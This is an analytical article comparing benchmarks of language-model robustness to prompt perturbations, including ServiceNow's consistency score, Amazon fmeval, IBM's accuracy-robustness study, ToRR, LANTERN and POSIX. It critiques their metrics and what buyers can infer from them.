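In the paper's example, 50 of 100 pairs differ in content, and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality, so the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The quality delta is a share of the 50 pairs that differ in content, so the product is 15 out of 100. The score is therefore one minus the share of pairs that differ in both content and quality.

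Question answering has five quality ratings and summarisation has two, so an answer has more chances than a summary to change in at least one rating. If each rating had an independent 10% chance of changing, at least one would change in 19% of summaries and 41% of answers. A low score on one task may therefore partly reflect the number of ratings.

The team also sent each model the same prompt twice. These repeats averaged 94.32 out of 100, so about 5.7% of pairs changed in content and quality with no perturbation, even though the models ran with randomness turned down as far as their makers allow. Inconsistent judging may account for some of this. General edits averaged 85.51, so about 14.5% of pairs changed, and repetition alone would explain more than a third of those changes.

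The baseline also helps to interpret differences between models. Under general edits, Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored 92.49 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 scored 90.68. On repeated prompts, Ministral had scored 98.32 and GPT 5.2 had scored 93.27, so the edits lowered Ministral's score by 5.8 points and GPT 5.2's by 2.6. Ministral is still the more consistent choice here, because users experience the total variation. The drop from the baseline suggests how much a developer could gain by cleaning up the input, so correcting users' typing before it reaches GPT 5.2 would probably help very little.

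### What the tables show

These are the average scores over five runs:

| Model | Overall | Same prompt | General | Positional | Format | Multilingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 91.01 | 93.27 | 90.68 | 91.22 | 91.25 | 89.06 | 90.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 90.20 | 95.31 | 90.07 | 86.89 | 91.00 | 86.82 | 91.36 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.40 | 98.32 | 92.49 | 78.92 | 89.45 | 89.12 | 87.66 |
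| GPT 5 Mini | 88.55 | 93.86 | 87.96 | 87.87 | 86.36 | 85.74 | 89.53 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 87.29 | 93.54 | 88.21 | 73.00 | 89.10 | 85.78 | 88.53 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 84.35 | 92.95 | 85.31 | 83.04 | 82.06 | 77.67 | 85.04 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 82.45 | 96.58 | 84.50 | 74.31 | 85.26 | 75.22 | 78.82 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 82.03 | 92.09 | 83.26 | 66.29 | 85.20 | 82.07 | 83.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.48 | 95.32 | 82.88 | 68.53 | 75.49 | 75.25 | 79.83 |
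| Gemma 3 4B | 75.92 | 93.45 | 79.15 | 66.26 | 74.78 | 67.24 | 74.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.52 | 92.80 | 76.15 | 63.33 | 74.49 | 56.97 | 53.40 |
| Average | 83.65 | 94.32 | 85.51 | 76.33 | 84.04 | 79.18 | 82.06 |

Size doesn't predict these scores well. Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B both have 8 billion parameters, but their scores differ by almost 20 points. The newest model in the table dates from December 2025, so the table is useful for seeing how much models can differ, but not as a current ranking.

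The overall score appears to include the unperturbed baseline. An equal average of the baseline and the five perturbed groups matches the published total to within 0.01 for seven models, and to within 0.1 for all but GPT OSS 120B. Including the baseline favours models that respond consistently when the same prompt is repeated. Ministral leads GPT 5 Mini by 0.85 points overall, but by only 0.04 when the average covers just the perturbed groups (87.53 against 87.49).

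The paper is inconsistent about which group is hardest. Its introduction says that models are least robust to multilingual and cross-lingual changes, "followed by" positional ones, but the positional average is the lowest of the three. Even the order of the averages is uncertain, because the positional scores of the two GPT OSS models varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 18.9 and 20.9 points. Without those two models, the positional and multilingual averages are nearly equal, at 77.8 and 78.1. For the larger GPT OSS model, one run near 36 and four near 82 would produce the published figures, so a fault in a single run might explain the variation.

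The hardest type of change varied by model, so the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the order of difficulty is consistent across model sizes. Positional changes produced the lowest score for six of the 11 models, multilingual changes for GPT 4.1 and the three GPT 5 models, and cross-lingual changes for Llama. An average over all 11 models is therefore little help to someone who will deploy one of them.

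According to the abstract, minor perturbations reduce performance by up to 40 percentage points. The closest figure in the table is Llama's 39.4-point drop in consistency, from 92.80 on repeated prompts to 53.40 on cross-lingual ones. This does not mean that 40% more of the answers were bad.

### Languages, output formats and changing templates

Ministral and GPT 5.2 both score about 89 for an assistant that receives and answers messages in the customer's own language. If the instructions stay in English while the documents and replies are in two other languages, GPT 4.1 scores highest, at 91.36. Ministral's score drops to 87.66 and varies more between runs.

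Models with equal scores can also behave differently. Averaged over the eight languages in the results, 61% of GPT 5.2's content changes also changed the quality, compared with 28% of Ministral's. Given their multilingual scores, the content must have changed in about 18% of GPT 5.2's answers and about 39% of Ministral's. A company that has to give every customer the same facts may therefore prefer GPT 5.2. The paper's breakdown by language reports only the quality delta, so it doesn't show which model is most consistent in, say, Japanese. Some of the language effect may also be due to bad translations, because language experts checked the translated prompts but nobody checked the machine-translated cases and chats.

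Anyone who needs a fixed output format should ignore the overall format score. Ministral had the highest Markdown score of any listed model, at 96.30, but scored only 58.03 for YAML, where GPT 5.2 scored 91.52. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML, yet its format score is 75.49, almost exactly the average of its other four formats. Mistral Small scored 35.00 for XML. Weighting all five formats equally would give it a format score of 75.2, but the published score is 85.26, about what it would be without XML. Invalid replies therefore seem to have been excluded from the format score or given very little weight. A buyer should test the format the application uses and count how many replies the receiving software can read.

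Positional scores matter when the prompt template will change, for instance because several teams write their own or a developer expects to keep revising one. GPT 5.2 leads Ministral by 12 points on positional score, though they are less than two points apart overall. Bogavelli and colleagues recommend models with high positional scores for fixed templates, which seems backwards, since a developer whose prompt order never changes can test that order and ignore the rest. An assistant that searches for documents and pastes them into the prompt is an exception, because the document order may differ between questions even though the template is fixed. The published positional score combines reordered documents with relocated instructions, so the developer of such an assistant would have to test document order separately.

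### Consistently poor answers can score well

The quality delta penalizes a model equally whether its answers get better or worse when a user adds a comma. It doesn't penalize a model that gives the same useless answer every time.

Suppose two models each answer 100 requests in an original and an altered version, and someone marks every answer as adequate or inadequate. In this invented example, each change in adequacy comes with a change in content:

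| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate in both versions | 60 | 85 |
| Adequate only in the original | 0 | 10 |
| Adequate only in the altered version | 0 | 5 |
| Inadequate in both versions | 40 | 0 |
| ServiceNow score | 100 | 85 |

Model X has a perfect robustness score, but Model Y gives more adequate answers to both the original requests (95 against 60) and the altered ones (90 against 60), so Y is the better choice for almost any application. Similarly, in earlier tests by Ackerman and colleagues, Granite 13B was among the most robust of seven models but performed worse than the others on average. The most accurate models were only moderately robust.

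The first thing to measure alongside the ServiceNow score is therefore the quality of the answers to both original and altered prompts. The four counts in the table measure this and also separate losses from gains. A summary might count as "adequate" if it includes the customer's problem and its resolution and invents nothing.

The benchmark's test material gives buyers another reason to test models on their own. GPT 4.1 generated the 420 problems, the team curated them, and GPT 4.1 then generated cases, chats, questions and documents based on them. One sample case has labels for "Root cause" and "Resolution", and the summarising prompt asks for the main problem, the key events and the final resolution. Real support notes often don't label this information so clearly. Nearly all the problems concern IT, and the team tested each perturbation separately.

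GPT 4.1 also judged the quality of the answers in three of the four tasks, and it was one of the candidates, finishing second. A judge that gives nearly all of its own answers the top rating will record fewer changes in quality, which raises its consistency score. Favouring its own style doesn't always have this effect, because it may overrate both answers in a pair equally. Its familiarity with material it wrote could also help its score. The paper doesn't measure either effect, and GPT 4.1's lead over third place is only 0.8 points. The team says experts tuned the judge's instructions to agree with human ratings, but it gives no agreement rate. A buyer can have a model from another company judge the same answers and have staff mark a sample by hand.

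The small standard deviations, such as 0.07 for GPT 5.2's overall score, also aren't enough to choose between models with similar scores. They measure variation across repeated runs on the same 420 problems, and the scores could change more with a different set of problems.

### Amazon's semantic robustness test

Amazon offers a simpler test in fmeval, its open-source library for evaluating language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes three perturbations: typos from hitting a neighbouring key, random capitals, and spaces added or removed at random. Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives customers access to models from several companies, has a related test. AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock* lists the same three edits and adds converting text to lower case and writing numbers as words. Neither test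 covers reordered instructions, output formats or other languages. fmeval's built-in datasets are only in English, though users can supply their own data.

For tasks with reference answers, fmeval scores the model's answer to the original input, *s*, and its answers to *P* perturbed versions, *s₁* to *s_P*. The result is the average absolute change:

$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}|s-s_i|.$$

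If a model answers the original question correctly and gets three of five perturbed versions right, the change is 2/5, or 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the model gets the original wrong and two of the five versions right. Lower values count as more robust, so the measure, like the ServiceNow score, doesn't distinguish changes from right to wrong from changes from wrong to right. The formula also doesn't include repeated runs of the original question, so any ordinary variation in the answers adds to the result.

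A sample report in the paper shows how the measured change can mislead. On two sets of trivia and search questions, model-4 had an exact-match score of 0 and a change of 0, so it looks perfectly robust, but only because it never gave an exactly matching answer. On a set of yes/no questions, under a slightly looser matching rule, its original score was 0.02 and its average change was 0.046. Losses can account for at most 0.02 of that change, so more than half of it must have come from wrong answers that became right.

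Open-ended text has no reference answer, so fmeval compares outputs using the word error rate. This is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one output into the other, divided by the number of words in the latter. Changing "this is a cat" to "this is a dog" gives 0.25. A harmless paraphrase can produce a much higher rate, and a wrong dosage in a long answer barely raises it. Bogavelli and colleagues found that measures of word overlap and sentence similarity captured changes in meaning less well than a judge model.

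AWS's *Evaluate the performance of an Amazon Bedrock model* says users can compare results to pick the model that best suits their needs, and it lists semantic robustness among the measures. Schwöbel and colleagues work through such a choice with seven anonymous models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. The more accurate models tended to have larger absolute changes in score, since they had more correct answers to lose. Dividing the change by the original score showed model-2 to be the most robust on almost every measure, and it was also among the most accurate. Model-3 was accurate too and produced far less toxic text, with a total of 0.07 over seven categories compared with 0.47 for model-2. Schwöbel and colleagues keep both as finalists and say the choice depends on the application's needs, including cost and whether the developer wants an open model that is easy to modify.

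## The IBM study: whether accuracy already predicts robustness

A buyer could skip perturbation tests if the most accurate model were reliably the most consistent. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research, MIT and the Weizmann Institute, come close to recommending this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that robustness follows mastery of a task, because questions that are easy for a model stay easy whatever the wording. On this view, earlier studies found models brittle because the tasks were hard. They conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, and that very high accuracy on a task is a sign that a model is ready for use. Romanou and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from Brittlebench.

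### Nine models on easy and hard tasks

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Range over the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 97% | 95–97% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 92% | 88–94% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 76% | 70–84% |
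| RewardBench | Judging which answer is better | 73% | 67–78% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 61% | 50–80% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 45% | 34–68% |

Each model answered every question in 24 configurations. These combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures (0.2 and 0.6). The noise settings were no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and random strings at both ends of the prompt. This made 9 × 6 × 100 × 24 = 129,600 answers.

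Robustness here means output consistency, and a question counts as consistent only if all 24 answers match. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy went with 1.05 extra points of consistency. On IMDB, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

Some of this link comes from how the two scores are defined. A model is consistent on a question if it gives the same answer to every version, whether that answer is right or wrong. The share of questions it gets right in every version can't exceed its average accuracy, so a model with 45% accuracy on GPQA can be consistent on more than 45% of the questions only if it gives the same wrong answer to every version of some of them.

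### The random baseline

The paper compares each result with the consistency a model would reach if every answer were an independent draw, with the model's overall accuracy as the chance of success. At 80% accuracy, the chance of getting all 24 versions right is

$$0.8^{24} \approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5%. At 97% it is about 48%. For the nine models on IMDB the baseline ranges from 33% to 54%, well below their actual consistency. On the four harder datasets it is practically zero.

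Beating this baseline shows that a model's errors cluster on certain questions. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the baseline treats all questions as equally hard, and errors will cluster on any test that mixes easy and hard questions. For example, a model might always get 60 of 100 questions right and get each of the other 40 right half the time. Its accuracy would be 80% and its consistency about 60%, more than a hundred times the baseline, even though its answers change on 40 of the 100 questions.

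The baseline also can't separate the effect of the perturbations from ordinary randomness, because both temperatures allow some chance variation and the team ran each configuration only once.

### Choosing between models on one task

The 92.4% figure pools easy and hard datasets, but a buyer compares models on one task. By the paper's rounded scores, about 87% of the variance in accuracy across the 54 pairs comes from differences between datasets. The regression therefore mostly shows that models are more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science. It could fit just as well even if accuracy were a poor predictor of which of two models is more consistent on film reviews.

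The paper reports two exceptions, both involving OpenAI's open-weight models. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differ by one point in accuracy (both round to 94%), but their consistency is 78% and 56%. On MMLU, their accuracy differs by 6 points and their consistency by 40%, which apparently means percentage points. A less accurate model can also be more consistent. Llama 4 Scout scored only 88% on BoolQ, but its consistency was 70.4 points above its random baseline, which puts it near 75%, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b.

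Gpt-oss-20b gave about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400 on BoolQ. Its answers changed on 44 questions, so on average it got each of these wrong in at most about three of the 24 versions. The larger model made a similar number of errors, but its answers changed on half as many questions. Someone who asks a question once is about equally likely to get a right answer from either. The larger model is the better choice if, for example, two customers with the same claim must get the same decision. Some of the smaller model's inconsistency may be due to formatting, since the comparison ignores only capitals and spacing, so a reply with an extra word counts as a different answer.

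The argument does support using accuracy as a first filter on saturated tasks, where good models already score close to the maximum. All nine models were fairly consistent on IMDB, and a model that scores 70% on such a task can be dropped without a perturbation test. Accuracy helps much less in choosing among the models that remain. On IMDB they were within two points of one another in accuracy, but the most consistent model changed its verdict on 6 reviews in 100 and the least consistent on 19. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that high accuracy could indicate readiness in fields such as healthcare, where these rates might be too high.

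The team tested no closed models, because of the cost, and used only mild perturbations. It warns that the conclusion may not extend to strong adversarial attacks, changes that alter the meaning, or models that use tools.

### ToRR: the same claim tested on tables

The paper's second source of evidence is ToRR, a benchmark for reasoning about tables that Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Mighty ToRR*. Its ten datasets contain tables from sources such as financial reports, Wikipedia and scientific articles. Fourteen models answered about 100 questions from each dataset, with every table shown in 35 forms. These forms combine seven text formats, such as HTML, CSV and JSON, with five layouts: the original, reordered rows, reordered columns, rows and columns exchanged, and added empty rows.

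ToRR calculates robustness from scores rather than from the answers. For each question, it takes the gap between the best and worst of the 35 scores, averages the gaps and subtracts the result from 1. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between this measure and performance "at the dataset level". Correlating the published overall scores of the 14 models also gives 0.91, so they probably calculated the correlation across models, using each model's average over the ten datasets. That would make it more relevant to a buyer than the pooled regression.

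The link is less dependable on single datasets. The 2026 paper reprints ToRR's scores for two of them, which allows a check:

| | WikiTQ (questions about Wikipedia tables) | FinQA (financial calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of performance | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Range of robustness | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| Correlation across the 14 models | 0.98 | −0.11 |

The WikiTQ result supports the IBM argument, though three weak models strengthen the correlation. Without them it is 0.73, and models with similar scores can still differ in robustness. Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.86 and 0.85, but their robustness was 0.75 and 0.61. On FinQA, the most robust model was Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 4% of the answers right. It was robust mainly because it failed on most questions whatever the format. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.61.

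*The Mighty ToRR* concluded that none of the models was robust. Its best model had an overall robustness of 0.70, so the best and worst formats were 30 points apart on an average question. The correlation of 0.91 is compatible with this, because it shows only that better models tend to be more robust, not that any is robust enough.

The same data show why a buyer needs several prompts even to measure accuracy. When the team ranked the models on FinQA using one table format at a time, the rankings agreed poorly, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.35 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). *W* rose to 0.93 when each ranking used 11 formats. Across the benchmark, 50 questions in two formats ranked the models about as reliably as 100 questions in one. A buyer who uses several prompts can calculate consistency from the same answers, so dropping the robustness test saves very little.

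The accuracy figure in the IBM regression is an average over all 24 configurations, so a buyer who has that average has already run the perturbation test. A score from a single prompt may be a much worse guide to robustness.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an extreme example. It reports results for ten small instruction-tuned models (1 to 8 billion parameters) under four prompts on SST-2, another test of whether film reviews are positive. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompt was 2.8 points for Qwen 2.5 3B, 50 points for Mistral 7B and 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the DeepSeek model must have scored at least 91.6% with one prompt and at most 8.4% with another.

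Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower score probably reflects the scoring method more than the model's understanding of reviews. If the scorer read only the first character of each reply, as it did for the multiple-choice tests, it would mark a model wrong for starting with its reasoning. On science questions, this kind of scoring cut the average accuracy of five models from about 80% to 14% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Whatever the cause, a buyer who had tried only the best prompt would have thought the DeepSeek model had mastered the task.

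### Hard tasks, weak models and agents

More accurate models can be less stable when the task is hard for all of them. This happened among seven models in the earlier IBM study by Ackerman and colleagues. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, where accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%, the more accurate models generally changed less under perturbation (a correlation of −0.91 between accuracy and the unsigned effect size). On factual questions, where accuracy ranged from 13% to 39%, the more accurate models changed more (a correlation of 0.99), because a model that answers few questions correctly has few correct answers to lose.

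The IBM claim fits the positive correlation between accuracy and consistency that Lunardi and colleagues found among larger models, but not the negative correlation they found among smaller models. Both correlations pool six datasets.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They ran 15 closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the team used the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed an earlier check. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions.

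Sensitivity to paraphrase still varied substantially between models, and the latest ones generally showed only modest improvements. On GAIA, robustness had no systematic relationship with task difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness follows from mastery. But Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness as accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original, capped at 1. A model that falls from 20% to 19% gets the same 0.95 as one that falls from 100% to 95%, and answers that change from right to wrong are offset by answers that change from wrong to right. Agent tasks are also far from saturated, and the IBM team had excluded tool use from its claim. The results are therefore a reason not to extend that claim to agents, but they don't refute it for simple classification.

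### How high consistency can go with a large prompt share

Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open-weight models' results to perturbations. This can be true even with the high consistency on IMDB and BoolQ, because the total variance is tiny when a model is nearly always right. The model described earlier, for example, was unstable on only one question in a hundred, yet its brittleness share was about 50%. Romanou and colleagues also treat their figure as an upper bound, since it includes any random variation between runs.

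Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no configuration setting, such as the type of noise or the temperature, accounted for more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores. This looks even harder to reconcile with Brittlebench, but the analysis counts only shifts in average accuracy over all nine models. It therefore misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out, which the brittleness share includes.

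Even 0.5% of the variance can be a sizeable shift in accuracy, because most of the variance in right-or-wrong marks comes from other sources, such as differences between questions. The largest share was for noise on RewardBench. Dividing the published sum of squares, 20.98, by the 21,600 answers and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points between the noise settings. The range of a set of values is always at least twice their standard deviation, so average accuracy differed by at least six points between the best and worst settings. That difference is large compared with the gaps between models, since six of the nine were within five points of the leader on RewardBench, though the paper describes these effects as having limited practical impact.

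## Instruction-tuned models compared with their pretrained versions

Makers of open-weight models often release both a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned version of it. Comparing the two shows how instruction tuning changed robustness, which matters to a team deciding which one to build on. Two studies seem to disagree about the effect. Kodavali and Singh (2026) report in *LANTERN*, a benchmark from Samsung, that instruction-tuned models are more resilient. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* that ordinary instruction tuning often makes a model more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Both studies concern general instruction tuning. Training a model for one task, as Choi did with Qwen3, is a separate step with its own results.

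### Typos in LANTERN

Kodavali and Singh tested twelve open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, none newer than 2024. Eight of them form four matched pairs. The questions come from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems about short narratives. In 10%, 30% or 50% of each question's words, the team introduced a typo, doubled a letter or removed one. These are the MMLU scores with typos:

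| Model | Clean score | 10% of words | 30% | 50% | Drop at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained-only | 49.59 | 47.98 | 45.98 | 44.56 | 5.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 56.87 | 55.90 | 54.01 | 52.29 | 4.58 |
| Gemma 7B, pretrained-only | 61.75 | 60.95 | 59.42 | 58.33 | 3.42 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 50.22 | 48.70 | 45.82 | 43.63 | 6.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained-only | 63.44 | 61.64 | 59.50 | 57.69 | 5.75 |
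| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 68.02 | 66.22 | 63.41 | 60.89 | 7.13 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained-only | 59.14 | 57.44 | 55.47 | 52.71 | 6.43 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 59.63 | 58.37 | 56.00 | 53.90 | 5.73 |

The instruction-tuned model has the smaller drop in two pairs and the larger drop in the other two. The pairs split the same way when compared by relative degradation, and when tested with doubled letters and with missing letters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is more accurate than its pretrained version at every level of typos, so a buyer would still choose it. But its lead shrinks from 4.6 points on clean questions to 3.2 when half the words contain typos, whereas greater resilience would widen the lead.

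Results on the other benchmarks are inconclusive. With typos in half the words, the instruction-tuned model's score drops less in eight of 15 usable comparisons, but Llama's Instruct version drops more on all four benchmarks. Many of the differences are also small. When Kodavali and Singh regenerated their data with three random seeds, the MMLU scores had average standard deviations of 0.47, 0.48 and 1.01 points.

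The sixteenth comparison, Gemma 2 2B on MMLU-Pro, is unusable. The pretrained-only model's score rose from 7.35% on clean questions to 20.75% with typos in half the words, and the instruction-tuned model's rose from 9.38% to 26.81%. A fault in the clean runs is a better explanation for these increases, though Kodavali and Singh treat them as robustness. Most MMLU-Pro questions have about ten options, so both clean scores are around or below what guessing would give, and typos are very unlikely to triple a score. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also has two different clean scores on GPQA, 34.38% in one table and 31.92% in another.

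### Altered answer options

LANTERN also changes the answer options. Three of the four changes replace a wrong option with "None of these", "All of the above" or a combination such as "Both A and B". The correct answer stays the same, so these changes count as meaning-preserving, though they can make a question easier or harder. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.4% when "None of these" replaced a wrong option, perhaps because this removed a tempting alternative.

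The "All of the above" results are some evidence that instruction tuning improves robustness. Mistral's MMLU score fell by 33 points for the pretrained version and 18 for the instruction-tuned version, and the tuned model also did better in both Gemma pairs. Llama is again the exception, as its pretrained version lost 2.0 points and its tuned version lost 5.2.

The fourth change replaces the correct option with "None of these", so the model has to rule out every other option instead of recognising the right one. This is a new task, and a score on it doesn't measure robustness to a meaning-preserving perturbation. Llama's pretrained version fell to 5.4% on MMLU and its Instruct version to 14.8%. The instruction-tuned model had the smaller drop in all four pairs. This is LANTERN's most consistent result in favour of tuning, but it shows only that the tuned models did better on the new task.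 Some of the new questions may also have the wrong answer key, because if a question asks for the best description and that option has been removed, the second-best is a defensible choice.

On MuSR, where questions have few options, the same change raised most scores. Llama's pretrained version rose from 38.6% to 63.6% when "None of these" was correct, but fell to 20.8% when it was wrong. The higher score reflects a bias, since Kodavali and Singh note that models favour such phrases when there are only two or three options, whatever the other options contain.

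### The evidence behind LANTERN's conclusion

The claim that instruction-tuned models are more resilient comes mainly from a different test, IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Kodavali and Singh report an average degradation of 2.85% and say that instruction-tuned models held up better, but they publish no IFEval scores for individual models. Their evidence is that instruction-tuned models consistently beat their pretrained versions in accuracy. But a model trained to follow instructions should score higher on IFEval whether or not anyone perturbs the prompts, and its score could still drop more when they are perturbed.

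Their grouping of the models is another problem. They cite Phi-4's low score as evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model and that alignment and fine-tuning matter, as if Phi-4 lacked such training. But *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Phi-4 as instruction-tuned, and if that is right, its low score counts against their conclusion. They also call pretrained-only models, "particularly those in the LLaMA family", unstable, citing an average drop of about 4% for Llama models, but three of the four Llama models they tested are instruction-tuned.

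The changes to IFEval also create new tasks. One altered prompt requires four responses instead of two, and another bans semicolons instead of commas, which is usually an easier rule to follow. A third requires a reply in all lowercase letters and then forbids lowercase letters, because the edit changed only the second instruction. The checking program tests for capitals, so it fails a model that follows the first instruction. LANTERN therefore shows that tuned models often score higher on perturbed questions, but not that instruction tuning generally reduces the drop in score.

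*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) found a clearer advantage for instruction-tuned models under a different kind of stress, blocking the tokens a model prefers as it writes its answer. At the mildest setting, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B kept 90% of its previously correct answers to school mathematics problems, while the pretrained version kept 25%. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (16% and 14%), and on trivia questions it was small in every family. Instruction tuning may help a model recover in the middle of a calculation without making it less sensitive to a typo in the question.

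### The prompt sensitivity index

Chatterjee and colleagues measured sensitivity with an index that they had introduced a year earlier. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compare the probabilities of a model's responses instead of marking them right or wrong. Take *N* prompts with the same intent, *x₁* to *x_N*. Let *yⱼ* be the model's response to prompt *xⱼ*, and *Lⱼ* the number of tokens in that response. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

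$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\bigl|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\bigr|}{L_j}.$$

Each term compares the probability of a response under another prompt with its probability under the prompt that produced it. Dividing by *Lⱼ* keeps long responses from dominating. POSIX averages ψ over all prompt sets, and a score of 0 means the probabilities never change.

Like output consistency, the index ignores whether responses are correct. It can also get worse while accuracy gets steadier. In this invented example, a model chooses the more probable of two one-token answers to a question with two wordings, and A is correct:

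| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, first wording | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Probability of A, second wording | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability of B, first wording | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Probability of B, second wording | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Answers chosen | A, then B | A, then A |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| ψ | 0.12 | 0.46 |

Before tuning, each chosen answer has a probability of 0.45 in one case and 0.40 in the other. The absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.118 for both answers, so the average, ψ, is also 0.118. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60 for both answers, and ψ is 0.460. Tuning has made the answers correct and consistent but nearly quadrupled the index.

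A user who always receives the most probable answer would prefer the tuned model. The change in probability matters more to a developer who uses the probability as a sign of confidence, for example by sending any answer below 0.8 to staff for checking. Whether a person checks the answer would then depend on the prompt's wording.

Long responses complicate the comparison further because a model can express the same content in different words. If tuning teaches a model to strongly prefer one phrasing for each prompt, the phrasing it prefers for one prompt may be improbable under another, even when the two responses have the same content. According to the 2024 paper, these differences in wording can raise the index.

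Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation for why equivalent prompts produce different probabilities at all. They represent two prompts by the internal vectors **h₀** and **h₁** that a model computes from them. For small differences, the change in the log probability of the next token is approximately limited by

$$|\Delta \log P| \le \lVert\nabla_{\mathbf h}\log P(\mathbf h_0)\rVert\;\lVert\mathbf h_1-\mathbf h_0\rVert.$$

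In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors for equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones, so the limit was too loose to guarantee similar probabilities. A loose limit doesn't prove that the probabilities differ much. The better evidence is that sensitivity consistently fell when Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to be equal at one layer.

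### Separate loss weights for prompts and responses

During training, a model adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, which is high when it gives the training text a low probability. Ordinary instruction tuning counts only the response tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the prompt tokens a weight λₚ and the response tokens a weight λᵣ. For one example with prompt tokens *p₁* to *p_m* and response tokens *r₁* to *r_k*, the loss before averaging is

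$$-\lambda_p\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(p_j\mid p_{<j})\;-\;\lambda_r\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(r_j\mid p, r_{<j}).$$

The training code adds up the weighted loss over all examples and divides by the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Ordinary instruction tuning gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and response tokens a weight of 1. If the log probabilities add up to −20 for the prompt and −6 for the response, the loss sum is then 6. With weights of 0.2 for the prompt and 0.6 for the response, it is 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, and more than half comes from the prompt.

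The team tried six values from 0 to 1 for each of the two weights, leaving out the case where both are 0, which gave 35 combinations. They ran every combination with five pretrained-only models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 1,000, 52,000 and 150,000 examples, for a total of 525 training runs. Because they did the tuning themselves, they knew what training each model had received after pretraining, but released instruction-tuned models have usually also been trained on human preferences.

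Ordinary instruction tuning gave the least sensitive model in one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Since 35 settings were compared each time, an average setting would be expected to come first in about 0.4 combinations (15/35), so this is not a poor result. The comparison with the pretrained-only models is more informative. Ordinary tuning often made a model more sensitive, and for Llama 3 8B it did so on all three datasets. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity.

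As a possible reason, Chatterjee and colleagues note that ordinary tuning lowered the probability that models gave to the prompts themselves, which they suspect harms a model's understanding of instructions. The weighted loss reversed this change for the Llama and Gemma models. But a lower response weight may also reduce sensitivity by teaching the model less about how to respond. When the response weight was 0, no model improved on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational replies.

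The team therefore recommends a moderate response weight as a compromise between accuracy and stability. The best weights raised average benchmark scores by 6.55% relative to ordinary tuning, but nine of the 15 gains were below 5%. The gains are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks it reports results on.

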